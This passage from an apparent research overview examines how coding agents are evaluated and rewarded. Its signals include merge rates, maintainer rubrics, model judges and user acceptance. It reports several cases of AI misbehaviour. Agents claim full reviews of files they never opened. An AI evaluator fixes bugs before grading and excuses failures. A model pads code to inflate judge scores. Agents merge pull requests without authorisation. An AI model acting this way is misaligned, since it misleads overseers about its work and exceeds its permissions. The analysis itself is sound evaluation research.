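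Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Pull Request Decision Explained*, fitted a statistical model to 3.3 million closed pull requests from 11,230 projects. The submitter made the final decision on 43.6 per cent of the requests. The table shows six factors and each one's share of the variation the model explained, first for all requests and then for those decided by someone other than the submitter.

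| Factor | All requests | Someone else decided |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter made the decision | 31.2% | – |
| How long the request stayed open | 21.1% | 43.1% |
| Whether it had comments | 12.0% | 25.4% |
| Submitter belongs to the core team | 5.3% | 0.05% |
| Number of other open requests | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Number of files changed | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Core members seem to have an advantage, but it nearly disappears when someone else decides whether to merge their pull requests. The advantage probably came mostly from permissions, since core members can merge their own pull requests and outsiders can usually only close theirs. Earlier studies disagreed about whether a contributor's standing matters. *A Preliminary Analysis on the Effects of Propensity to Trust* cites some in which projects treated outsiders and core members alike, and one in which contributors whom the core team knew did better.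 The size of the code change mattered little in Zhang's data.

Requests that stayed open longer or had comments were less likely to be merged. These were the two strongest remaining factors, but they don't explain much, because a maintainer who dislikes a patch may take longer over it and write more about it. In projects with automatic builds and tests, the share of failed runs accounted for 18 per cent of the explained variation, so a merge partly reflects the test results.

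*On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions* (Legay and Decan, 2018) found that, in three large projects, people contributed less after a rejection. This limits how much unwanted work any one person sends. A company that runs agents has no such limit, so if it counted only merges, it could raise its count by opening ten times as many pull requests.

### METR's comparison of tests and maintainers

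METR compared the two signals directly in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx, to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR presented each patch as a pull request in a private copy of the project and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written it.

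The main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the benchmark's tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and found only one task where a valid patch had failed the tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR used that figure to adjust for noise in the maintainers' decisions. If the maintainers would merge 34 per cent of a model's attempts, the model's adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50 per cent. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

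After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Even allowing for the noise, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The adjustment is reasonable but rough. It corrects for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for bad ones that they accept. If they accept 68 per cent of good patches and 10 per cent of bad ones, a merge rate of 34 per cent means that 41 per cent of the patches are good, not the 50 per cent that the adjustment gives. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 42 and 62 per cent. METR's published intervals do not include this uncertainty.

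Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not solve the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. These reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

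Some rejected patches were close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore tried a laxer standard, under which a patch succeeded if it was more than 80 per cent of the way there. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so objections to small details can't explain the gap.

The evidence about progress over time is much weaker. Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

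METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. A maintainer's comment such as "use the existing helper function" might have made many of the rejected patches acceptable, as might better instructions at the start. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and its successors may do much better. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet than usual.

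In this study, the maintainers' decisions were more valid than the tests, because the maintainers caught broken and badly written code that had passed the tests. Their decisions were also less reliable, since they rejected about a third of the code that their own projects had accepted. Using the majority decision of three maintainers would raise the acceptance rate for good patches only from 68 to 76 per cent, even if their disagreements were independent.

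### Merge rates of agents' pull requests

Agents now open pull requests in ordinary projects, where they can respond to review. *AIDev* (2026) describes 932,791 such requests from GitHub. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars. OpenAI's Codex opened 65 per cent of the requests in this subset, according to the counts in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), so any overall merge rate mostly reflects how often Codex's requests are merged.

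Two studies in this collection report quite different merge rates. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) counted 7,156 closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) averaged each agent's merge rates across task types.

| Agent | Closed requests with outside comment | Average across task types |
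|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77.9% | 83% |
| Cursor | 74.5% | 67% |
| Claude Code | 71.9% | 66% |
| GitHub Copilot | 68.0% | 45% |
| Devin | 61.6% | – |

Much of the 23-point difference between Copilot's merge rates could come from how each study treats requests that are still open. If maintainers have merged 45 of an agent's 100 requests, closed 21 and left 34 open, its merge rate is 45 per cent of all requests but 68 per cent of those with a decision. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) also leaves out open requests, on the grounds that they are still in development. That is reasonable for a request opened yesterday, but it overstates the merge rate of an agent whose requests maintainers have ignored for months.

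The ranking of agents isn't stable either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (July 2026) found that Claude's pull requests were significantly more likely to succeed than those of Copilot, Cursor or Devin, with no significant difference from Codex. Merge rates for Claude, Copilot and Devin were higher in the last quarter of the study period than in the first, while Codex and Cursor had their lowest rates in the last quarter.

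Agents also get different kinds of work. Codex's merge rate was 92 per cent for documentation, against an average of 83 per cent. Suppose two equally good agents each get 92 per cent of their documentation changes and 75 per cent of their new features merged. If documentation makes up four fifths of the first agent's work and one fifth of the second's, their overall merge rates will be 89 and 78 per cent. An agent that can choose its own tasks could therefore raise its rate by correcting typos and avoiding hard bugs.

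Merge rates also depend on how people use an agent. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* explains that maintainers assign issues to Copilot, which then opens a pull request automatically, while developers launch Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly. A developer who dislikes the result can discard it before anyone else sees it, so that attempt isn't counted in the merge rate, whereas Copilot's failures are more likely to be recorded.

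Often nobody other than the submitter seems to have looked at the code. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), only 39.7 per cent of the 33,596 requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2 per cent had a formal review. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open requests through the account of the developer who launched them, who may also have permission to merge. In that case, a merge is evidence that a user was satisfied, but not that a second person checked the work. Letting submitters decide on their own requests doesn't necessarily inflate the merge rate. In Zhang's data on human programmers, requests were less likely to be merged when the submitter made the decision, after controlling for other factors, perhaps because people close their own requests when a comment reveals a problem.

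Overworked maintainers could distort the merge rate in either direction, by merging patches they have barely read or closing them unread. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of this, since the number of open requests accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation. But their data end in 2019, when maintainers could assume that someone had spent time writing each patch. An agent may now write a patch in less time than a maintainer needs to review it.

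For these reasons, a merge rate of 78 per cent in one project can't be compared directly with 62 per cent in another. A fairer comparison would use similar tasks in the same project, and someone other than the person who launched the agent would decide whether to merge. Little data is available for this, because only 8.3 per cent of the projects in the subset received requests from two or more of the five agents.

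### Rewarding similarity to the merged patch

Even if their decisions were perfect, maintainers could not review enough patches to grade a training run. METR's four maintainers reviewed about 340 patches, while one of Xiaomi's training updates used about 25,000 attempts. A company that wants to train on merges therefore needs a substitute for maintainer review.

Meta's SWE-RL, a training method from 2025, uses patches that maintainers have already merged as reference answers. The model reads an issue and the relevant code and writes an edit. A malformed edit gets a reward of −1. Any other edit gets a reward from 0 to 1, based on how closely its text resembles the merged patch. A common way to calculate this similarity is 2M / T, where M is the number of characters in matching stretches and T is the total number of characters in both texts.

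Suppose the merged fix for the shop's discount function ended with the first line below. Comparing single lines gives these scores:

| Line | Correct price? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `return round(price - cut, 2)` | Yes | 1.00 |
| `return round(price * (100 - percent) / 100, 2)` | Yes | 0.73 |
| `return round(price + cut, 2)` | No | 0.96 |

The third line adds the discount instead of subtracting it, yet it gets a higher reward than a correct solution that uses different arithmetic. So this reward also has easy-to-produce false positives and false negatives.

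Scoring a patch by its similarity to the merged one also has advantages. No code has to run, so Meta could use merged pull requests from projects whose old versions no longer install, and the model has no tests to edit or special-case. The model also gets partial credit for finding the right file and the right function, guidance that GenProg's search mostly lacked. Meta's 70-billion-parameter model solved 41 per cent of SWE-bench Verified after this training, so it had learned from the reward to write patches that work, not just patches that resemble merged ones. But a model that already writes good patches gains little from imitating how one programmer wrote a fix.

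### FrontierCode's maintainer-written rubrics

Another substitute is to have maintainers write down in advance what they would require. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, did this for a benchmark called FrontierCode, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented in June in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 maintainers from 36 open-source projects created its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. A task consists of a short description, the project's own guidelines and a rubric that combines several kinds of check:

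- Hidden tests check whether the patch works. A language model can adapt them to the names the agent chose, which avoids failing a good patch for calling a function something else.
- The agent's own tests have to fail on the original code.
- Limits on the files and number of lines changed catch unnecessary edits.
- A language model reads the patch for matters such as readability and the project's conventions.

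The maintainers also tested their own rubrics by trying to pass them with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. They then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference one to see whether the rubric would reject it.

Some items in a rubric are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails them. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0, so an agent can't make up for broken code with good style. Otherwise, the patch's score is the weighted share of the items it satisfies. Suppose the shop's rubric gives 5 points for correct prices, which is a blocker, 3 for reusing the existing rounding function and 2 for clear names. A patch that charges the right price and has clear names but duplicates the rounding code scores 7 out of 10. A patch that satisfies the other two items but charges the wrong price scores 0, where a plain weighted average would have given it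 5.

Blockers can be strict. One task in a C++ project was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print all warnings. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output was identical, so no ordinary test would have caught this. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. The rubric makes this a blocker, so the patch scores 0. A real maintainer would probably have asked for a correction and merged the next version, but in FrontierCode, as in METR's study, the agent can't revise its patch after review.

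Cognition advertises that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81 per cent lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. But elsewhere in the same announcement, Lu and colleagues describe the 81 per cent as a reduction in all misclassifications, including false negatives, compared with "other leading benchmarks". If SWE-Bench Pro accepted 20 per cent of wrong patches, the first claim would mean that FrontierCode accepts 3.8 per cent, but it wouldn't show how many correct patches FrontierCode rejects. The figure comes from Cognition's own analysis, and the tasks are private, so outsiders can't easily check it. Still, the care that went into the tasks makes a large improvement plausible.

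### Reading FrontierCode scores

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on all three of FrontierCode's nested subsets. It scored 13.4 per cent on Diamond (the 50 hardest tasks), 34.3 per cent on Main (the 100 hardest) and 51.8 per cent on Extended (all 150). On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7 per cent. A headline could therefore have accurately given the best model's score as either 13 or 52 per cent, depending on the subset.

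A month later, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) listed Opus 4.8 at 46.5 per cent on the Main subset of version 1.1. That is 12 points above the model's earlier score, so the difference must come from either the revision or the way Cognition ran the model.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with 43 per cent more blockers. Scores fell again:

| Model | Version 1.1, Main | Fall in points | Version 2.0 |
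|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

The scores of 45.5 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 46.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 come from different versions, so they don't show that Opus 5.5 is slightly worse. Comparisons within one column are sound enough, and version 2.0 separates the models much better than 1.1 did.

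By version 2.0, the rubrics were stricter than the projects' own standards for merging code. In 80 per cent of that version's tasks, the reference solution differs from the merged pull request, up from 60 per cent in the first version. Reviewers often found edge cases that the merged code did not handle, and an automated audit found a security vulnerability in one project's implementation, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. These findings are a further reason not to follow SWE-RL in treating the merged patch as the right answer.

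Cognition has a commercial interest in these results, since it trains its own coding models and sells an agent that can run competitors' models. It hasn't obviously favoured itself, as its SWE-2 model came third of the eight on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0. Outside confirmation is limited. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* uses scores from Cognition's data, but Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* includes its own implementation of version 2.0, with 132 tasks.

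SWE-2 fell in the ranking because Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition trained it, does badly on the new tasks in version 2.0. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 was 5.8 points ahead of Kimi K3 on version 1.1. On version 2.0, which came out seven weeks later, it was 6.2 points ahead. The gain from Cognition's training therefore carried over to the new tasks, which is evidence against Cognition having tuned SWE-2 to version 1.1.

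Pan and colleagues write that Cognition also applies the principles behind FrontierCode in training, though it may not use maintainers' rubrics to reward models. At 40 hours a task, writing rubrics for the 1,568 tasks in one of Xiaomi's updates would take about 31 years of full-time work. A company could reuse the tasks or have a model write the rubrics, but a model-written rubric no longer records what a maintainer would accept. The items that a language model grades would also be much easier to exploit in training than in a benchmark, because the agent could learn what that particular grader scores highly.

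## Approval by human and AI reviewers

Many companies require another programmer to read and approve a change before it is merged. The reviewer often writes "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". A language model can now review a change in seconds, for any number of attempts, which makes approval a tempting reward for coding agents.

Approval can reflect different judgements. *Software Engineering at Google* describes changes that need two approvals. A fellow engineer checks that the code is correct, and the owner of that part of the codebase then considers, without reading every line, whether the change belongs there.

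### What reviewers find

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, sorted the findings of 23 student reviews and nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software. Leaving out false alarms, 77 per cent of the company's findings and 85 per cent of the students' were faults that did not affect what the program did, such as uninformative names, but made the code harder to understand or change. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found a similar ratio, 75 to 25, among more than 1,400 changes that programmers made during reviews in two open-source projects.

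One reason is that the developers had tested their code before the review, so the most obvious bugs were already gone. Approval therefore adds most when it covers qualities that tests don't measure, such as the code's structure, which can affect how long later changes take. In an experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, programmers worked on two programs that did the same thing. Adding features took 28 per cent longer and fixing errors 36 per cent longer in the program with the poorer structure.

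Programmers expect review to find bugs. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), and 44 per cent named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only 14 per cent of 570 review comments at Microsoft were about defects, while 29 per cent suggested improvements such as removing unused code. Most of the defects were small logic errors, and only five comments concerned security.

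A reviewer has to understand a change to find its deeper defects, and the programmers described this understanding as the hardest part of reviewing. Ninety-one per cent said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82 per cent said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly more detailed and insightful. One senior developer had often seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems.

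The share of comments doesn't show how many defects the reviewers missed, and one comment about a wrong price may be more useful than ten about naming. Still, an approval is stronger evidence that the reviewer found the code readable than that the code works, and its value depends a good deal on who the reviewer is.

### Reviewed code and later bugs

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, examined whether reviewed code has fewer bugs later. They used four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component of a release, they counted the defects that programmers fixed in the following six months. Their counts allow a simple comparison between components in which every change went through review and the rest:

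| Release | Defects in fully reviewed components | Defects in other components |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Full review was associated with far fewer defective components in one release but more in another. This comparison is crude because components differ in size, past defects and the number of people working on them. After accounting for these differences, McIntosh and colleagues found that the share of changes reviewed was associated with defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK but not in the other two releases.

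The way changes were reviewed was a better guide to defects. Among fully reviewed components, those with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases with enough data. Authors approving their own changes was also linked to more defects in Qt 5.0.0, as was approval at more than 200 lines an hour in Qt 5.1.0. The largest estimate was five later defects in a typical Qt 5.0.0 component whose authors had approved at least 84 per cent of the changes themselves, though McIntosh and colleagues rounded all such estimates up to whole numbers.

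The lack of discussion may not have caused the bugs, because a team that has lost interest in a component may both discuss it less and test it less. Some of the least discussed parts of Qt existed only for compatibility with an older version. According to Doğan, who researches bad habits in code review, a larger study by Thompson and Wagner of 3,126 GitHub projects also found fewer later issues and security bugs where more people took part in reviews. Discussion is therefore useful to monitor, but it would be a poor target because a reviewer who has to comment can leave an empty comment such as "nice work".

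### Large changes and unread approvals

*Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs (2020)* describes a 2006 study at Cisco in which reviewers found the most defects per line in changes of under 200 lines. Above about 300 lines, they also began to find fewer defects per hour. The blog Entropic Thoughts gives a similar limit from a 2010 book. In the first hour of review each day, a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes if they read fewer than about 50 lines in those ten minutes. A 1,000-line change would take more than three hours at that speed.

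Reviewers do not seem to give large changes the extra time they need. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster? (2022)* found that the size of a pull request made no difference to how long it took to be accepted or merged. These times include waiting as well as reading, so reviewers may have spent longer reading the large pull requests, but they are unlikely to have spent ten times as long on a change ten times the size.

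An approval without comments can mean that the change was flawless or that nobody read it. Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, 2024) found that 64.7 per cent of the pull requests they studied in five large projects had reviews without comments. Such reviews were superficial 3.5 times as often as reviews with comments. Programmers also added more code after the approval, which the reviewer had not seen. But people reopened the related issues no more often, so probably many of these approvals did no harm.

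Coding agents produce more code than their users can read at 200 lines an hour. If Anthropic's 45-fold rise takes an engineer from 100 lines a day to 4,500, reading a day's code would take 22.5 hours. Either people skim the code or models do much of the reviewing. The data on agents' GitHub pull requests showed that some agents' code gets no outside review. Zhang of Transluce found real sessions in which agents merged pull requests into a project's main code without authorisation.

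### Good rankings from poor single verdicts

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team tried using a model to review web pages, where passing tests is little evidence that a page looks right. The judge received each page's code and screenshots and scored them against a checklist. The checklists averaged 25.9 items. More than a third of the items covered whether features worked, and the rest covered content, appearance, layout and similar matters. The team compared the judge's scores with people's preferences, using pages that eight models made for 671 tasks.

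The rank correlations mean that the judge ordered 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models the same way people did, depending on which of two Qwen models was judging. But when comparing two individual pages, it agreed with people in only 34 to 41 per cent of 15,698 comparisons. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement if every comparison had a winner, so in many of the disagreements, presumably one side declared a tie and the other did not.

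A judge can rank models well despite this because a ranking averages many comparisons. Suppose people prefer model A's page to model B's in 60 per cent of tasks and never declare a tie. The judge prefers A's page in 40 per cent of tasks and B's in 30 per cent, and calls the rest ties. Suppose also that its verdict on a particular task is unrelated to people's. The two then agree in

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 36 per cent

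of comparisons, yet both put A first. Qwen's data had about 560 comparisons for each pair of models, and over that many, this judge would put A ahead more than 99 times in 100.

The same judge would be useless for training, because GRPO relies on comparing one model's pages for the same task, and the judge in the example can't identify the better ones. Qwen's real judge may well do better, but its ranking of the models isn't evidence that it does. Of the two judge models, the one that ranked the eight models more accurately also agreed with people less often on single pages. Test coverage had a similar weakness as a measure of model-written tests.

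Low agreement alone need not ruin training, because random errors mostly slow learning. Training goes wrong when the judge consistently rewards something that people don't care about.

### Longer code for higher scores

When the Qwen team rewarded a model using judges that saw only code and still screenshots, the model learned to raise its scores by writing more and more CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls how a page looks and behaves. The effect was much like paying a programmer by the line, although nobody had asked the judges to count lines.

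A screenshot can't show whether a button works, so a judge that has only screenshots and code must guess, and a large amount of plausible code probably helps the guess along. The team's remedy was a judge that operates the page:

1. One model reads the structure of the page and writes a list of actions. For the online shop, it might enter a discount code, click "Apply" and open the basket.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
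3. Another model scores frames from the recording, together with the code, against the checklist.

Training with this judge led to higher test scores than training with either kind of static judge, and code length stayed stable. If the "Apply" button does nothing, the total in the recording stays the same, however much code surrounds the button.

The Qwen Team's explanation is that the reward now comes from the page's behaviour instead of its source code. This can't be entirely right, because the judge still receives the code, even though it no longer has to rely on it. Human ratings also provide some evidence. When the team used the judge to pick training examples from sets of four attempts, an intermediate model's score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

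The first model writes all the actions in advance, which saves money and avoids compounding errors, but the judge can't follow up on anything odd that appears halfway through. A checkout that works for the planned clicks but fails when a customer goes back a page could still get full marks.

### Evaluating a whole codebase

An agent that writes an entire project from a description produces far more code than a web page contains, and the Qwen Team used a second agent to evaluate the code. The evaluator turns the description into a checklist, examines the code and gives an overall score. To check these scores, the team collected up to four attempts at each of 104 projects from a range of models and compared the evaluator's scores with the results of the original projects' tests.

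The first version of the AI reviewer often read the code without running it and passed code that looked right but was wrong. When the team told it to run tests, it checked functions one by one and gave high scores to projects that could not load their own parts. It also raised scores by sometimes fixing bugs before grading the code, by running tests that the other agent had left in the project instead of writing its own, and by making excuses for failures.

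The team revised the instructions to address the faults one at a time. With the first revision, the evaluator picked the attempt with the best test results in 57.9 per cent of cases, and with the fourth, in 67.4 per cent. A fifth revision added more rules and lowered the figure to 59.6 per cent, apparently because the model could not follow all the rules.

With better instructions, the evaluator made fewer wrong choices, but the average shortfall in score did not shrink. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attempts it chose scored an average of 0.086 below the best available with the first revision of the instructions and 0.089 below with the fourth, because the average wrong choice lost about 0.27 instead of 0.20. The task was also easier than grading in training, since the attempts came from different models and the team had selected them to have widely different test scores. Even so, training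 examples the evaluator selected gave better results than examples chosen at random.

### Reviews that skip files

The Qwen Team studied its evaluator's actions, so it could see that the evaluator had not run the code. Someone who asks an agent to review a project usually sees only the final report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which compares such reports with the agents' actions. Twelve models each did up to five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files for a job fitted into each model's context, the text it can take in at once.

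The standard for opening a file was lenient. One line found only in that file was enough, even if it turned up in a search or a subagent read it. By this standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of these incomplete runs, the report was misleading, because it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The models differed in how they misled:

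| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete: admitted it | Incomplete: did not mention it | Incomplete: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |

(The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete runs.)

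Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8 per cent, but their users knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

The rate of two thirds does not apply to ordinary reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent may also have good reason to search a project instead of opening every file, but that does not justify claiming to have read files it never opened.

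A likely cause of false reports is training with graders that see only the report. If an honest "I read 30 of the 40 files" scores lower than "I reviewed all the files", training reinforces the false claim. Smyth and colleagues did not test this, but they cite OpenAI's conclusion that o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Zhang (2026) also warns about evaluators that give agents credit for claiming success. In the real conversations Zhang examined, users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out a false report.

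Giving more of the work to subagents does not solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to do so, the agents opened every file more often, but 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that were still incomplete hid the gap. A company can do better by checking the agent's log, since a simple program can list the files the agent never opened. If this check were used as a reward, an agent could easily satisfy it by reading one line of each file. Even without such a reward, in 17.8 per cent of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

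### Faults that model reviewers miss

A reviewer can read everything and still miss mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) asked coding agents whether implementations were correct, and the agents were right 53 per cent of the time. Salesforce similarly reports that, on its VIBEPASS benchmark, models that write code almost perfectly struggled to find subtle faults in nearly correct programs. These results fit Rajan's finding that a model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests.

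Most known biases of model reviewers favour approval. These reviewers pass plausible code they haven't run, excuse failures and give extra credit for length. In training, a bias towards approval is more dangerous than one towards rejection, because it rewards bad work.

### Human spot checks

People can help agents correct some mistakes without reviewing everything. Gupta gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. The agents completed 95 per cent of single requests but only 51 per cent in chains, mainly because they built on mistakes they hadn't noticed. When an agent was told from outside "that's wrong" after a failed request and allowed one repair, the figure rose to 59 per cent. The gain is modest, but the agents weren't told what was wrong. The feedback also depended on knowing that the request had failed, which a human reviewer won't always know.

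People can't check every attempt in training. At ten minutes each, checking even 1 per cent of the attempts in one of Xiaomi's updates would take about 42 hours, and it would hardly discourage cheating. If a cheat earns 1 point when nobody checks it, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed 99 points for cheating to lose points on average, and a penalty that large would outweigh every other reward.

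Spot checks are more useful for measuring the judge. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen approvals and find none that is wrong, the judge's rate of false approvals is probably below 1 per cent. This assumes that reviewers notice every mistake, but they miss some. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate that reviews catch 60 per cent of a product's defects. At that rate, if reviewers found six false approvals, the sample would contain about ten. Reviewers can also be persuaded. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a corresponding gain in accuracy. Reviewers should therefore run the code and look at the log before they read the agent's report.

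People can check some of the attempts themselves and use what they find to improve the AI judge that grades the rest. Zhang of Transluce did this by rewriting the judge's rubrics by hand and adding examples from sessions that people had checked. A random sample shows how often the judge is wrong, but people should also check extra attempts among the highest scores, where mistakes in the model's favour are concentrated. They have to repeat these checks during training as the model learns new ways to get scores it doesn't deserve.

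## Acceptance and feedback from users

Reviewers judge code for a project, but the person who asked for the work usually knows best what it was meant to do. Users also react to coding tools all day without being paid for it, by keeping or deleting suggestions and by thanking an agent or telling it to start over. A company can collect enough of these reactions to train a model. Whether it should do so depends on how well users can tell that a tool has helped.

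### Acceptance rate and felt productivity

GitHub Copilot began as a code completion tool. It suggests a line or block of code as a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept.

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users to about four weeks of usage records. The users rated 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 to 5, and the average served as a score for felt productivity. A typical acceptance didn't last long. The average user saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504, but only 241 of those were unchanged ten minutes later. The surviving suggestions might seem the better sign of a useful tool, but they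 tracked the users' opinions less well:

| Measure | Correlation with felt productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.24 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.17 |
| Characters accepted per hour | 0.16 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions accepted | 0.00 |

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough template that a programmer can rework may be more useful than an obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

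A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in users' opinions. A programmer who likes Copilot will probably accept more suggestions and also agree that it helps, whether or not it saves any time. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite an experiment in which people praised Copilot but finished tasks no faster than with an older completion tool. Third Bit mentions a study of 400 developers at one company that found a 33 per cent acceptance rate and high satisfaction. The study did not check whether the accepted code was correct or secure.

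The acceptance rate is also easy to inflate. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a tool could split each suggestion in half and show the second half after the user accepts the first. Suppose users accept 27 of 100 suggestions, which was Copilot's rate. With split suggestions, they would accept 27 of 100 first halves and then all 27 second halves. The acceptance rate would rise from 27 per cent to 43 per cent (54 of 127), but users would get the same code with twice as many key presses.

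### METR's trial of perceived speed

To check whether programmers are right about their own productivity, researchers need to measure how long their work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that did this. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When allowed, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They defined the tasks before the coin flip, so writing longer code or splitting work into smaller pull requests couldn't make the AI look better.

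The table converts the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The confidence interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the programmers' estimate is well outside that interval. They had hardly changed their minds after many hours of using the tools.

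The programmers could judge time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and the trial relied on them to report their own hours. But they misjudged how long a task would have taken the other way, which they could not observe because they did each task only once.

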